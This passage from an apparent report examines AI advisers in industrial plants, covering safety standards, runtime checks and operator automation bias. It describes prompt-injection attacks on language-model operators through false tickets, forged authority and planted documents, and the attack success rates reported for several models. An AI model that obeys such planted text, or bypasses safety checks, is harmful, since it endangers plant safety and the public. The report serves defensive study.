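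Many of the guardrails examine structured output, such as a formal request for an action or a citation of a procedure. Lee and colleagues suggest, as a plausible but unproven explanation, that Claude Haiku 4.5 put more of its harmful responses into ordinary prose, which the guardrails couldn't classify.

The evidence about the safety adviser, which is itself a language model, is more direct. In the records, Claude's adviser approved many requests based on false authority that GPT-5.4 mini's adviser rejected. With the guardrails on and the plant in normal operation, adding the adviser cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised it for Claude from 33.3% to 43.1%. An AI reviewer that runs on the same model as the operators may make the same mistakes.

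A plant would therefore have to retest its guardrails whenever it changed the model. The exact figures are tentative because each model ran with a single random seed and faced its own set of attacks. The simulator is a simplified text model with 14 plant variables. It can show how a team of language models responds to pressure, but it provides little evidence about how a real reactor would behave.

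### Newer models

All four models in NRT-Bench are small or mid-sized, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. The published results for newer models come from other tasks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external prompt-injection test.

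A low attack success rate in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

Newer models would probably resist many of the messages in NRT-Bench. Their response to a believable false ticket is less clear, because even the most robust model in the specification-document study accepted 45% of falsified facts. A model cannot determine from text alone whether a level sensor reads 0.5 m too high.

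### Limiting the adviser's access

Better access control can reduce the damage when a model is deceived. *Securing AI Agents* (Ganie, 2025) proposes role-based access control for industrial agents. Each user has one role, such as operator or administrator, and logs in with two-step authentication. The software checks every request to an agent against that role's permissions and records it.

These checks would stop a contractor from asking an agent to change a setpoint. But if an engineer asks the agent to process the contractor's ticket, an instruction planted in the ticket could take effect with the engineer's permissions. Two-step authentication wouldn't prevent this, because it verifies the engineer's identity and doesn't check the ticket's contents.

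Ganie also gives a formula for choosing roles, which minimises:

Σ (risk of permissions outside each user's role) + λ × Σ (cost of managing each role)

The factor λ sets the weight of the management cost. As written, the first term favours broad roles, because a role that grants every permission leaves none outside it. A plant should also count the risk of the permissions it grants, since these are the ones a deceived agent can misuse.

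David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading the contractor's ticket, the water company's agent could do only what the contractor could do. The company could also keep approvals in a separate system, as *NetInjectBench* does, so that a claim in a ticket that the manager approved it doesn't count as approval.

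For retrieved procedures, the company could keep a list of trusted documents and ignore everything else. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested such a list on an assistant that answers questions about building rules. The assistant retrieved 96.9% of the planted documents without the list and none with it. The list filters documents by origin, not accuracy, so it wouldn't stop a false notice from a compromised supplier that the company trusts.

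The full defence in that experiment also checked each answer against its sources and withheld any it couldn't confirm. This stopped every attack but left 76% of queries without a full answer. In a control room, no advice is usually better than wrong advice, but operators would soon stop consulting an adviser that so rarely gave a full answer.

### Whether operators notice wrong advice

Even if access limits prevent the adviser from changing a setpoint, an operator with permission to change it may do so on the adviser's recommendation. The closest experiments on operators acting on such recommendations come from simulated process control.

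For *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch trained 56 engineering students to find and repair faults in a simulated life-support system. Fourteen worked without help, and the other 42 used a conventional automated aid. One version only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the repairs, and the most automated carried them out once the student confirmed them. The researchers warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check its diagnoses.

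While the diagnostic aid was working properly, students using it diagnosed nearly all faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those working alone. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students using it accepted the error. Only one of the 14 students working alone misdiagnosed the same fault.

| What the aid did | Students who accepted its wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
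| Diagnosed the fault | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Diagnosed the fault and listed repairs | 7 of 14 (50.0%) |
| Diagnosed the fault and made repairs after confirmation | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

The differences between the versions were not statistically significant. An aid that only gives advice may therefore mislead people about as often as one that acts with their approval.

Requiring a cross-check would not have prevented most of these errors, because 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues use the term "looking but not seeing" for checking the readings without noticing that they contradict the aid.

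A second experiment, with 88 students, tested whether seeing the aid fail helps people reject its wrong advice. Of the 44 students who had never seen it fail, nine accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail once at the start of the session. Plants could therefore show operators wrong advice in a simulator before they rely on the adviser. However, the students worked with the aid for only a few hours, and the effect might fade after months of good advice.

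Explanations have a weaker record. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an automated aid recommended steering left or right. When its recommendation was wrong, people who could see its reasoning followed it 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people who couldn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations do harm, but it gives no evidence that they help. A language model given false facts by an attacker could be worse, because it can write a fluent explanation based on them.

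Job experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Control-room work is different, but the result is a reason not to assume that senior operators are immune to wrong advice.

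Adding a second person may not help either. *Check the box!* cites a flight-simulator study in which crews were as likely as individuals to rely too much on automation. People did better when the researchers had told them about this tendency and encouraged them to verify the system.

A more demanding cross-check would require the operator to write down an independent measurement before seeing the adviser's recommendation. This might prevent operators from looking at a reading without taking it in, although none of these experiments tested it. The measurement must also be able to reveal the false information. If a false ticket reports that the tank's level sensor reads too high, the operator needs to measure the water level by hand, because the screen relies on that same sensor.

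## Unsafe shutdown advice

Operators can often correct a bad setpoint before it does harm, but they have less time to correct bad shutdown advice and may be unable to reverse its effects. An AI adviser can get a shutdown wrong in three ways. It can advise operators to keep the plant running when it must stop, for instance by attributing a high tank reading to a faulty sensor. It can advise a needless stop. It can also correctly advise a stop but give the steps in the wrong order or at the wrong time.

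The safety instrumented system (SIS) uses its own sensors and logic to shut the plant down. It therefore protects mainly against a failure to shut down and usually does nothing to prevent a needless shutdown.

### Why stopping is not always safe

The tank's high-level switch ends the danger of overflow by stopping the pump, but in many other processes, stopping creates new hazards.

Advice to shut down a nuclear reactor is dangerous if following it also stops the cooling pumps or cuts off their power, because radioactive products in the fuel continue to decay and produce heat after the chain reaction ends. This decay heat is about 6.5% of full power at the moment of shutdown, 1.5% an hour later and 0.4% after a day. In a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal output, that is 195, 45 and 12 megawatts. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake,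 but the tsunami then disabled their cooling and three cores melted.

The order of steps also matters in a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat. Operators normally stop the feed first and keep the coolant and stirrer running while the remaining material reacts. If they stop the coolant first, the temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction and produces more heat.

In a power grid, a generator that stops needlessly can endanger customers far away. Supply falls below demand, and the spinning machines on the grid slow down as they give up stored energy. The frequency initially falls at this rate:

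rate of fall = (lost power × normal frequency) / (2 × stored energy)

If a 50-hertz grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 1 gigawatt of generation, its frequency falls by 0.125 hertz a second. Without reserves, it would reach 48.8 hertz, the point at which Great Britain begins to disconnect customers automatically, in just under 10 seconds. Reserves normally respond in time, but several needless shutdowns close together could exhaust them.

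Water disinfection shows how a partial stop can do harm without any obvious sign. Suppose the water company adds chlorine at the tank's inlet, and 60 cubic metres an hour flow through the 60 cubic metres in the tank. If the adviser stops the inlet pump, the tank runs empty in an hour, and the loss of pressure can draw dirty groundwater into leaking pipes. If it stops only the chlorine pump, untreated water mixes with the treated water:

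untreated share = 1 − e^(−t), with t in hours

With perfect mixing, 28% of the water in the tank is untreated after 20 minutes and 63% after an hour. The level stays at 3.0 m throughout, so neither the level sensor nor the high-level switch reacts.

### Why most calls for a stop would be wrong

A plant rarely needs an emergency stop, so even an accurate adviser can be wrong nearly every time it calls for one. Suppose an adviser decides every hour whether the plant should stop, and wrongly calls for a stop in 0.1% of the hours when none is needed. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it would cause about 8.8 needless stops if operators always obeyed.

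If the plant really needs to stop once in ten years, and the adviser never misses that event, it makes about 87.6 wrong calls for each right one. The share of its calls that are right is:

1 / (1 + 87.6) = 1.1%

The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

| Wrong calls when there is no need | Needless stops a year | Share of calls that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 8.8 | 1.1% |
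| 0.01% | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.09 | 53% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the adviser in the second row as 99.9% accurate. This is why CISA and its partners tell operators to compare an AI system's false positives with how often the real event occurs (the base rate of true positives).

The calculation treats each hour's error as independent. A dirty sensor might cause wrong recommendations for several hours in a row, which would mean fewer separate stops. Engineers could also require stronger evidence before the adviser recommends a stop, but it would then miss more real emergencies.

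An independent second check is more useful. If it always confirms a real emergency and wrongly confirms only 1% of the false calls, the needless stops fall to about 0.9 in ten years, and 53% of the confirmed calls are real emergencies. The second check does not bring this improvement if both checks use the same sensor or an attacker can falsify both.

### What an attacker gains from each error

A needless shutdown suits an attacker who wants to halt production or demand a ransom, and one convincing false reading or document may be enough to cause one. Restarting a large process can take days, and start-up is risky because temperatures and pressures change quickly. An attacker could also time the shutdown for when it would do the most harm, such as an evening peak in electricity demand.

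An attacker who wants to cause physical damage by keeping the plant running usually has to get past the SIS as well. A false maintenance report might lead the adviser to classify the tank's high-level switch as faulty and recommend bypassing it. An operator who followed this advice would disable that protection for the attacker.

An attacker can also use false shutdown calls to make operators ignore a correct one. The adviser already makes 8.8 false calls a year, and adding one a week would lower the share of correct calls from 1.1% to 0.16%. Operators might then reasonably ignore the adviser, but they would probably ignore it in a real emergency too. In the earlier experiment on automated fault diagnosis, people who had seen the aid fail once were better at rejecting its wrong advice. The same distrust could make them reject correct advice.

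The company's engineers may make this worse if they respond by raising the alarm threshold, or by labeling the attacker's false emergencies as normal operation and retraining the model on them. Either change could prevent the adviser from warning of a real emergency.

### How a safety system stays independent

An independent SIS needs its own sensors, logic and means of stopping the process, such as a separate valve. Other systems may read its status but should not be able to change its program or settings. Many safety controllers have a physical key that someone must turn before an engineer can reprogram them.

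The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants such as refineries. IEC 61511 requires companies to keep the ordinary control system separate enough that it cannot undermine the safety instrumented system (SIS), unless they build the control system to the same safety standard. It also requires them to assess the security risks to the SIS.

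Safety integrity levels (SILs) run from 1 to 4. For a safety function that rarely has to act, the level limits the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function doesn't work when needed.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Tests without a failure needed to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | About 300 |
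| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

The last column assumes that engineers want 95% confidence and have no evidence except the tests. If p is the upper limit on the probability of failure, they need about 3/p tests in a row without a failure. For a simple switch, they can instead use failure records from thousands of similar devices.

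Suppose the tank's switch fails at a rate of 0.01 a year and the company tests it once a year. A failure goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the probability of failure on demand is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is in the range for SIL 2. If the water reaches the switch once in ten years, the tank overflows about once in 2,000 years.

A manipulated AI controller could make the tank overflow more often without tampering with the switch. If it raised the water to the level of the switch every week, nearly every switch failure would lead to an overflow within days. The tank would then overflow about once in 100 years, 20 times as often as before.

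Designers often install three sensors and trip the plant when any two indicate danger. If each sensor fails on 1% of demands, independently of the others, two or more fail together on about 0.03% of demands. Common cause failures affect all three sensors at once, for example because someone calibrated them wrongly. If these make up 5% of each sensor's failures, the figure rises to about 0.08%. An attacker who can alter all three readings can cause such a failure deliberately, and two-out-of-three voting gives no protection against it. A safety integrity level (SIL) does not measure resistance to attack. IEC 62443 defines separate security levels for that.

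### Triton, an attack on the safety system itself

In 2017, intruders reached the safety instrumented system (SIS) of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware, known as Triton, that could reprogram its safety controllers. FireEye, the security company that investigated, reported that the intruders had gained remote access to an SIS engineering workstation. Some controllers then failed an internal check and went into their fail-safe state, which shut down the process and prompted the owner to investigate.

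FireEye thought the shutdown was probably accidental and that the attacker was still developing a way to cause physical damage. With the same access, an attacker could trip the plant needlessly or, far worse, disable the protection and use the ordinary controls to create a hazard.

Triton is relevant to how far a company can rely on its safety instrumented system (SIS) to contain a bad AI decision, although the attack did not involve an AI decision component. The SIS controllers were separate devices, but an intruder could still reach the computer that programmed them. If an AI adviser's server can also reach such a computer, someone who takes over the server may be able to corrupt both the advice and the SIS that should limit its effects.

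### Why a learned model is hard to certify

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the main international guidance on using AI in safety functions. It lists several obstacles to verifying a learned model, including the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage, unpredictable behaviour and drift. An engineer can check a high-level switch against a written rule, such as "stop the pump at 3.8 m", but a neural network derives its rule from data, and its parameters may be too complex for anyone to analyse.

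Emergencies are also rare in the training data. A plant that needs an emergency stop once in ten years has one example among 87,600 hourly records. ISO/IEC warns that a model that keeps learning may put too much weight on common conditions and overlook extreme ones that are critical to safety. Continued learning also makes the model behave differently from the version that engineers tested.

This plant would need 3,000 years to collect the 300 tests for SIL 2 from real emergencies, so its engineers would have to rely on simulation. If they retrained the model, they would also have to justify reusing old test results. Even then, the tests would show only how the model responds to simulated emergencies, while an attacker would look for inputs that make it fail.

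Belliardi (2026), in *Extract from Standards Landscape, Ongoing Activities & Strategy*, adds that some AI systems can give different outputs for the same inputs. This makes risk hard to quantify, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. Belliardi is secretary of the IEC committee on industrial automation but was giving a personal opinion.

ISO/IEC proposes levels for classifying AI by its relationship to the safety function. The table gives examples of these levels for the tank.

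| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make automated decisions | A model decides when to trip the pump |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but can't make automated decisions | A model checks the health of the switch |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system, which can (B1) or can't (B2) then make automated decisions | A model helps design the trip logic |
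| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The AI controller affects how often the water reaches the switch |
| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A model on an isolated server forecasts next year's demand |

The tank's AI controller therefore matters to safety even though it is not connected to the switch. ISO/IEC's example of level C is a change in the demand rate on a safety system.

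A second scale classifies the technology. Engineers can develop and review class I AI under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods to demonstrate the necessary properties, and no adequate methods are known for class III. Deep learning models are more likely to be in class II or III. Under this scheme, class III models and models that keep learning during operation are acceptable only at level D.

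### The standards now in preparation

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), voting on the third edition of part 1 closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). IEC says part 2 will add requirements on common cause failures.

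The new part 1 will clarify how the standard applies to AI. A draft from BSI, the British standards body, covers class I software directly and class II only in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The final wording may differ. The standard will require companies to consider deliberate attacks when they analyse hazards and risks, but otherwise leaves security to other standards, such as IEC 62443.

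TS 22440 will turn the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements. Its first part covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect against AI, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Belliardi listed all three parts as still in progress in May 2026. The comment period for the third part, which contains examples, had closed in April, according to ISO/IEC.

Process plants may have to wait longer for specific rules. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026) still includes the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 part 1, with its 2017 amendment. For now, an engineer who wants to put a learned model in a safety instrumented system (SIS) has guidance on how to justify it, but no finished set of requirements to meet.

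### Whether AI should make safety decisions

CISA and its partners advise against using language models for safety decisions, partly because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own. They also say that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety.

Some other kinds of AI could reasonably be allowed. ISO/IEC notes that AI may offer new ways to reduce risk, and its scheme permits class II models inside safety functions if engineers meet additional requirements. CISA and its partners list small predictive models that help a local controller keep a known safe state. Such a model has a narrow task and fixed inputs, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a language model that accepts any text.

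Human supervision can also introduce risks. ISO/IEC gives the example of a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road and takes over from an automated car because its caution seems unnecessary. An operator could likewise override a correct shutdown because it seems unnecessary.

One compromise would let the AI request a stop but never delay or cancel one. If the SIS remained unchanged, this would give the tank extra protection against overflow. But the AI could still cause needless stops, so the compromise is much better suited to a process that is safe when stopped than to a power grid or a water supply.

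### An agent that resets a live process

Some researchers want AI to decide when to interrupt a process during a cyberattack. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained a defensive agent for a small emulated network with two operator screens, an engineering workstation, two PLCs and two water tanks.

Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network traffic. It uses them to estimate how far an intruder has progressed, then chooses to do nothing, reset one of the three supervisory computers, reset one tank process or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its network address and passwords, which removes the intruder's access but can briefly interrupt the process.

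The agent learns to minimise a total cost, which for each 30-second step is:

cost = cost of compromised computers + cost of corrupted processes + cost of resets

The agent incurs a penalty of 10 for each step a tank process stays corrupted. The penalty is 3 for resetting a tank process, 2 for resetting a computer, and 12 for resetting everything. If the agent considered only the next step, it would reset a tank process whenever the probability of corruption exceeded 30%, because 0.3 × 10 = 3. At that threshold, 70% of the resets would be unnecessary.

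Le and Stadler recorded about 14 days of traffic, divided into 40,000 periods. Estimating how traffic depends on the full state of the network would have taken about 100 million measurements, so they modelled only how it depends on the attacker's current action. The best version of the agent tracked 500 guesses about the network's state. Against three types of attacker, it performed almost as well as an agent given the true state. In simulation, it also beat a simple rule that reset a component when its estimated cost passed a threshold.

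In *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, Pogorelec (2026) points out that the agent updates its guesses using a model of the attacker's behaviour. A real defender wouldn't have such a reliable model. Each test also included an attacker, so the results don't show how often the agent would reset a healthy plant during months without one. The agent makes more than a million decisions a year, so an error rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,050 needless resets a year.

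An intruder might exploit this by producing traffic that resembles an attack, causing the defence to interrupt the plant. The penalty for a reset is also the same whatever the process is doing, although an interruption could be harmless for a half-full tank but dangerous for a reactor that needs cooling. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety and plan to add safety constraints in tests with an industrial partner.

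*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) proposes a similar defensive agent that receives a penalty for unsafe choices during training. A separate shield enforces safety limits regardless of what the agent has learned.

### Judging the action apart from the diagnosis

An adviser may correctly identify a fault and still recommend a dangerous response. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for testing this. The adviser must submit a structured record of its diagnosis, proposed action, evidence and a way to recover if the action goes wrong. The framework evaluates the record with fixed rules and process models, and does not use a language model as the main judge.

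The record must pass five gates, numbered T0 to T4. The examples show how shutdown advice for a heat-producing chemical reactor could fail each one.

| Gate | What it checks | Advice that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and fits the plant's safety case | Close a valve that doesn't exist |
| T1 | The evidence is valid and current | Keep running because of an outdated temperature reading |
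| T2 | The adviser understands the hazard well enough, or refers the decision upward | Treat a loss of cooling as a minor sensor fault |
| T3 | The action follows procedure and is within the adviser's authority | Stop the coolant before the feed |
| T4 | The physical consequences are acceptable over a fixed period | Wait so long that the reactor overheats |

Only a record that passes every gate receives an overall score:

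score = 0.15 s₁ + 0.15 s₂ + 0.20 s₃ + 0.30 s₄ + 0.20 s₅

s₁ to s₄ measure quality at gates T1 to T4, and s₅ measures how useful the action is compared with other acceptable ones. Advice that scores zero for following procedure and authority but is perfect otherwise would receive 0.80 without the gates, but receives no score with them.

The framework also limits what the adviser may do, using three authority levels that roughly match advice, approval and action. The adviser can't gain authority by claiming that a situation is urgent. In one test case involving a distillation column, the adviser must refer the decision to someone else because it lacks the authority to act.

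Misra and colleagues count "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the adviser lacks authority. This removes the pressure to choose between running and stopping based on a doubtful reading. But the process continues while people verify the reading, so a hold can itself be a failure to stop. The T4 gate therefore checks for unsafe delay, and the adviser can't shorten the period over which the gate examines the consequences.

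The first release contains profiles of two processes, a cooled chemical reactor and a distillation column, both written by the same team. It has no separate set of adversarial cases, and Misra and colleagues have published no model scores. Its verdicts also depend on the rules and trusted data sources in each profile. If an attacker falsified readings from a temperature sensor that the profile lists as trusted, advice to keep an overheating reactor running could pass every gate.

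## Checking each action before it reaches the plant

A runtime check is a component outside the AI, and simpler than it, that tests each action the AI proposes and either releases it to the plant or blocks it. An attacker who has poisoned the AI's training data or planted text in the documents it reads must still get a harmful command past the check, which uses neither the data nor the documents.

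This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the example of a fast sorting program that engineers can't prove correct and a slow one that they can. The fast program is allowed to rearrange a list but not to add, change or delete anything, and a small program that has been proven correct checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.

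Control commands are harder to check because engineers often can't tell whether a command is correct. According to Sha, they only need to know whether the plant would stay stable after the command. The check rejects any command that might make the plant unstable and allows the rest.

### The steps of a check

Suppose the water company puts a runtime check between the AI controller and the PLC. Each action the controller proposes has to pass every step in the table. The tank's outflow is 60 cubic metres an hour.

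| Step | Rule for the tank | Proposal that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of commands | The AI may only request a new inflow | Change the PLC's program |
| Range limit | Inflow between 0 and 90 m³ an hour | Inflow of 200 m³ an hour |
| Rate limit | Change of at most 10 m³ an hour every five minutes | Jump from 60 to 90 m³ an hour |
| Predicted result | Level between 2.0 and 3.5 m for the next 30 minutes | Inflow of 70 m³ an hour when the level is 3.3 m |

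For the last step, the check calculates:

predicted level = current level + (inflow − outflow) × 0.5 h / 20 m²

If the level is 3.0 m, the check predicts that a command for an inflow of 70 cubic metres an hour will raise it to 3.25 m, and releases the command. At 3.3 m, it predicts that the same command will raise the level to 3.55 m, and blocks it. If a reading is missing, the check can't predict the level, so it blocks the command and passes the decision to an operator.

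The command list and fixed limits are easy to apply and always give the same answer. But *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rule-based checks don't capture how the process changes over time. For actions that unfold slowly, it recommends also monitoring them after release.

In the tank example, the level rises by 0.5 m an hour after the check allows the inflow of 70 cubic metres an hour. Half an hour later it passes 3.25 m, and the level predicted for the next 30 minutes exceeds the limit. The company should therefore repeat the prediction every minute for the command already in force. If that command fails the check and the AI doesn't propose one that passes, another controller has to take over.

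### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture provides this second controller. It pairs an unverified, high-performance controller with a simple, trusted one, and a monitor switches to the trusted controller before the plant becomes unsafe. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted factories to be able to install new software safely without halting production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* describes a plant that never adopted a successful process improvement because the last attempt to modify its PLC code had stopped the whole process.

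Sha and colleagues divide a plant's states into operational states, mishap states (which involve damage or injury), and the hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance between an operational state and a mishap state. If the level in the tank normally stays below 3.5 m and the tank overflows at 4.0 m, the margin against overflow is 0.5 m.

The monitor must switch to the trusted controller early enough for it to act. Suppose this controller, the PLC's conventional program, needs up to four minutes to stop the inflow. In the worst case, the AI is pumping 90 cubic metres an hour when customers suddenly stop drawing water. The level then rises by 4.5 m an hour, or 0.3 m in four minutes. To keep the water below the high-level switch at 3.8 m, the conventional program has to take over by 3.5 m, so the check uses that limit.

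The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. Its normal flight controller is complex, but its secondary controller uses the well-understood control laws of the older 747. Sha says the normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

In an early demonstration, Sha and colleagues invited visitors to insert bugs into software that balanced an upside-down pendulum, but the bugs could not degrade its control. A version with three computers, in which two could vote out the one in charge, also tolerated malicious changes by someone with full access to one computer.

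*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes later designs that use filters to adjust commands gradually instead of switching controllers. Such a filter might reduce the tank's inflow from 90 to 70 cubic metres an hour and leave the AI in control. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that engineers don't have to verify the backup controller in advance if runtime checks cover it too. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

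*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still bases its protection of running systems on Simplex, because advance testing cannot guarantee that a learned system will meet only situations its designers expected.

An attacker, unlike a software bug, may target the trusted controller. *S3A* (2012), which cites Stuxnet as an example, proposes that the monitor watch the state of the computer as well as the physical process. It also describes an earlier design that puts the trusted controller and the monitor on a separate chip. The water company should likewise avoid running the check on the AI's own server, where one intrusion could compromise both.

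### A check for power-grid commands

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) presents a runtime check for language-model agents that help run a power grid. The attacker can plant text in what the agent reads, such as a tampered work order, but can't operate the equipment directly. The agent has no direct access either and can propose only four kinds of action: changing a generator's output, opening a line, disconnecting some load (customers' demand), or doing nothing.

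The check applies each proposal to a model of the grid and calculates the resulting power flows:

p = AᵀBAθ and f = BAθ

Here p is the net power entering the grid at each node, θ is the voltage angle at each node and f is the flow on each line. The matrix A describes which nodes each line connects, and B describes the lines' electrical properties. The check solves the first equation for θ, then uses θ to calculate f.

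The release rule is:

G(x, a) = 1 if a is a valid command and F(x, a) is in S; otherwise G(x, a) = 0

Here x is the estimated state of the grid, a is the proposed action, and F(x, a) is the predicted state after the action. S is the set of safe states, in which the grid is connected, every line and generator is within its limits, and the disconnected load doesn't exceed fixed totals. If G is 1, the check releases the command. If G is 0, it blocks the command, lists the limits the action would break, and escalates to an operator or a separately certified controller.

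Suppose two identical lines each carry 40 megawatts to a substation, and each is rated for 54. Opening one line would put 80 megawatts on the other, so the check would block a command to open either line, however convincing the work order was.

Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside S, under three assumptions:

1. Every command passes through the check.
2. The equipment carries out only released commands.
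3. F predicts exactly all the quantities that define S.

If the check releases a command, G is 1, so the predicted state is in S. The real state matches the prediction by the third assumption, so it is also in S. The first two assumptions ensure that no command can reach the equipment another way. The third assumption is by far the hardest to meet because it requires accurate readings as well as an accurate model.

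The experiment used the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test grid with 14 nodes, five generators and 20 lines. Because this grid lacks suitable line ratings, Rafy set each rating at 1.35 times the line's normal flow, with a minimum of 25 megawatts. Of the 1,000 trials, 500 simulated an attack.

A program selected the proposals at random, with an 84% chance of an unsafe proposal in attacked trials and a 6% chance in ordinary trials. No language model took part. The table shows how many unsafe actions each defence let through.

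| Defence | Unsafe actions in 500 attacked trials | Unsafe actions in 500 ordinary trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 421 | 40 |
| Check of command format and ranges | 421 | 40 |
| Text filter | 210 | 40 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0 |

The 421 unsafe actions reflect the program's settings, so they don't indicate how often an attacker could deceive a real language model. The design also largely determined the text filter's result. The filter caught the two attack styles that contained words it searched for, but missed the other two, disguised instructions and false procedures. It also couldn't stop any of the 40 unsafe proposals in ordinary trials, which contained no malicious text.

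TwinGridShield's zero follows from Rafy's labelling, which used the same grid model, readings and limits to define unsafe actions as the check used to block them. The result therefore confirms that the program applies its own rule correctly, but not that a real grid would be safe. The check took at most 0.44 milliseconds in 95% of cases, though it would take longer on a large grid.

A further test, with 1,000 new proposals, introduced errors into what the check knew. The table shows the share of unsafe actions it accepted.

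| Size of error | Load measurements wrong by up to this amount | Line ratings this far below the modelled values |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Wrong line ratings did more harm than load errors because every line could carry less than its rating in the model, while the load errors were random and some cancelled out. An attacker who falsified load readings would shift them in the most damaging direction, so 5.63% is probably too low an estimate for a deliberate attack.

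Engineers can allow for such errors by setting stricter limits. If they reduced every modelled rating by 20%, the check would no longer overestimate the lines' capacity in the worst rating test. But it would block some safe actions when the original ratings were correct.

The model also leaves out voltage limits and cascading failures, and it tests only one action at a time. An attacker could use a series of permitted commands to bring the grid to the edge of S, where the next disturbance might overload it.

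### Five ways to check an agent

TwinGridShield checks actions with fixed equations, but a learned model can also do the checking. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares both kinds of check on a simulated chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column. When a fault occurs, a language-model agent proposes up to three commands, such as starting a standby pump.

All five configurations reject malformed commands and setpoints outside fixed ranges. One has no other checks. Another adds a judge, a second call to the same language model, which is the only learned check in any of the five. A third simulates the next 30 minutes. The last two use gates from ADMITBench. One of them uses T0 to T3, which apply rules, and the other also uses T4, which adds a simulation.

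Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. The table shows how many scenarios stopped the plant with each agent and check. In most tests, the agent acted when a new alarm or failure occurred, but in one test it could act every five minutes while the fault lasted.

| Agent | No further check | LLM judge | Simulation | Gates T0–T3 | Gates T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
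| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The judge increased the number of stops in two tests, reduced it in one and made no difference in the other two. It approved some actions that led to stops and rejected others that might have helped. Because the judge and the agent use the same model, they may make the same mistakes. The safety adviser in the simulated nuclear control room seemed to have this problem too.

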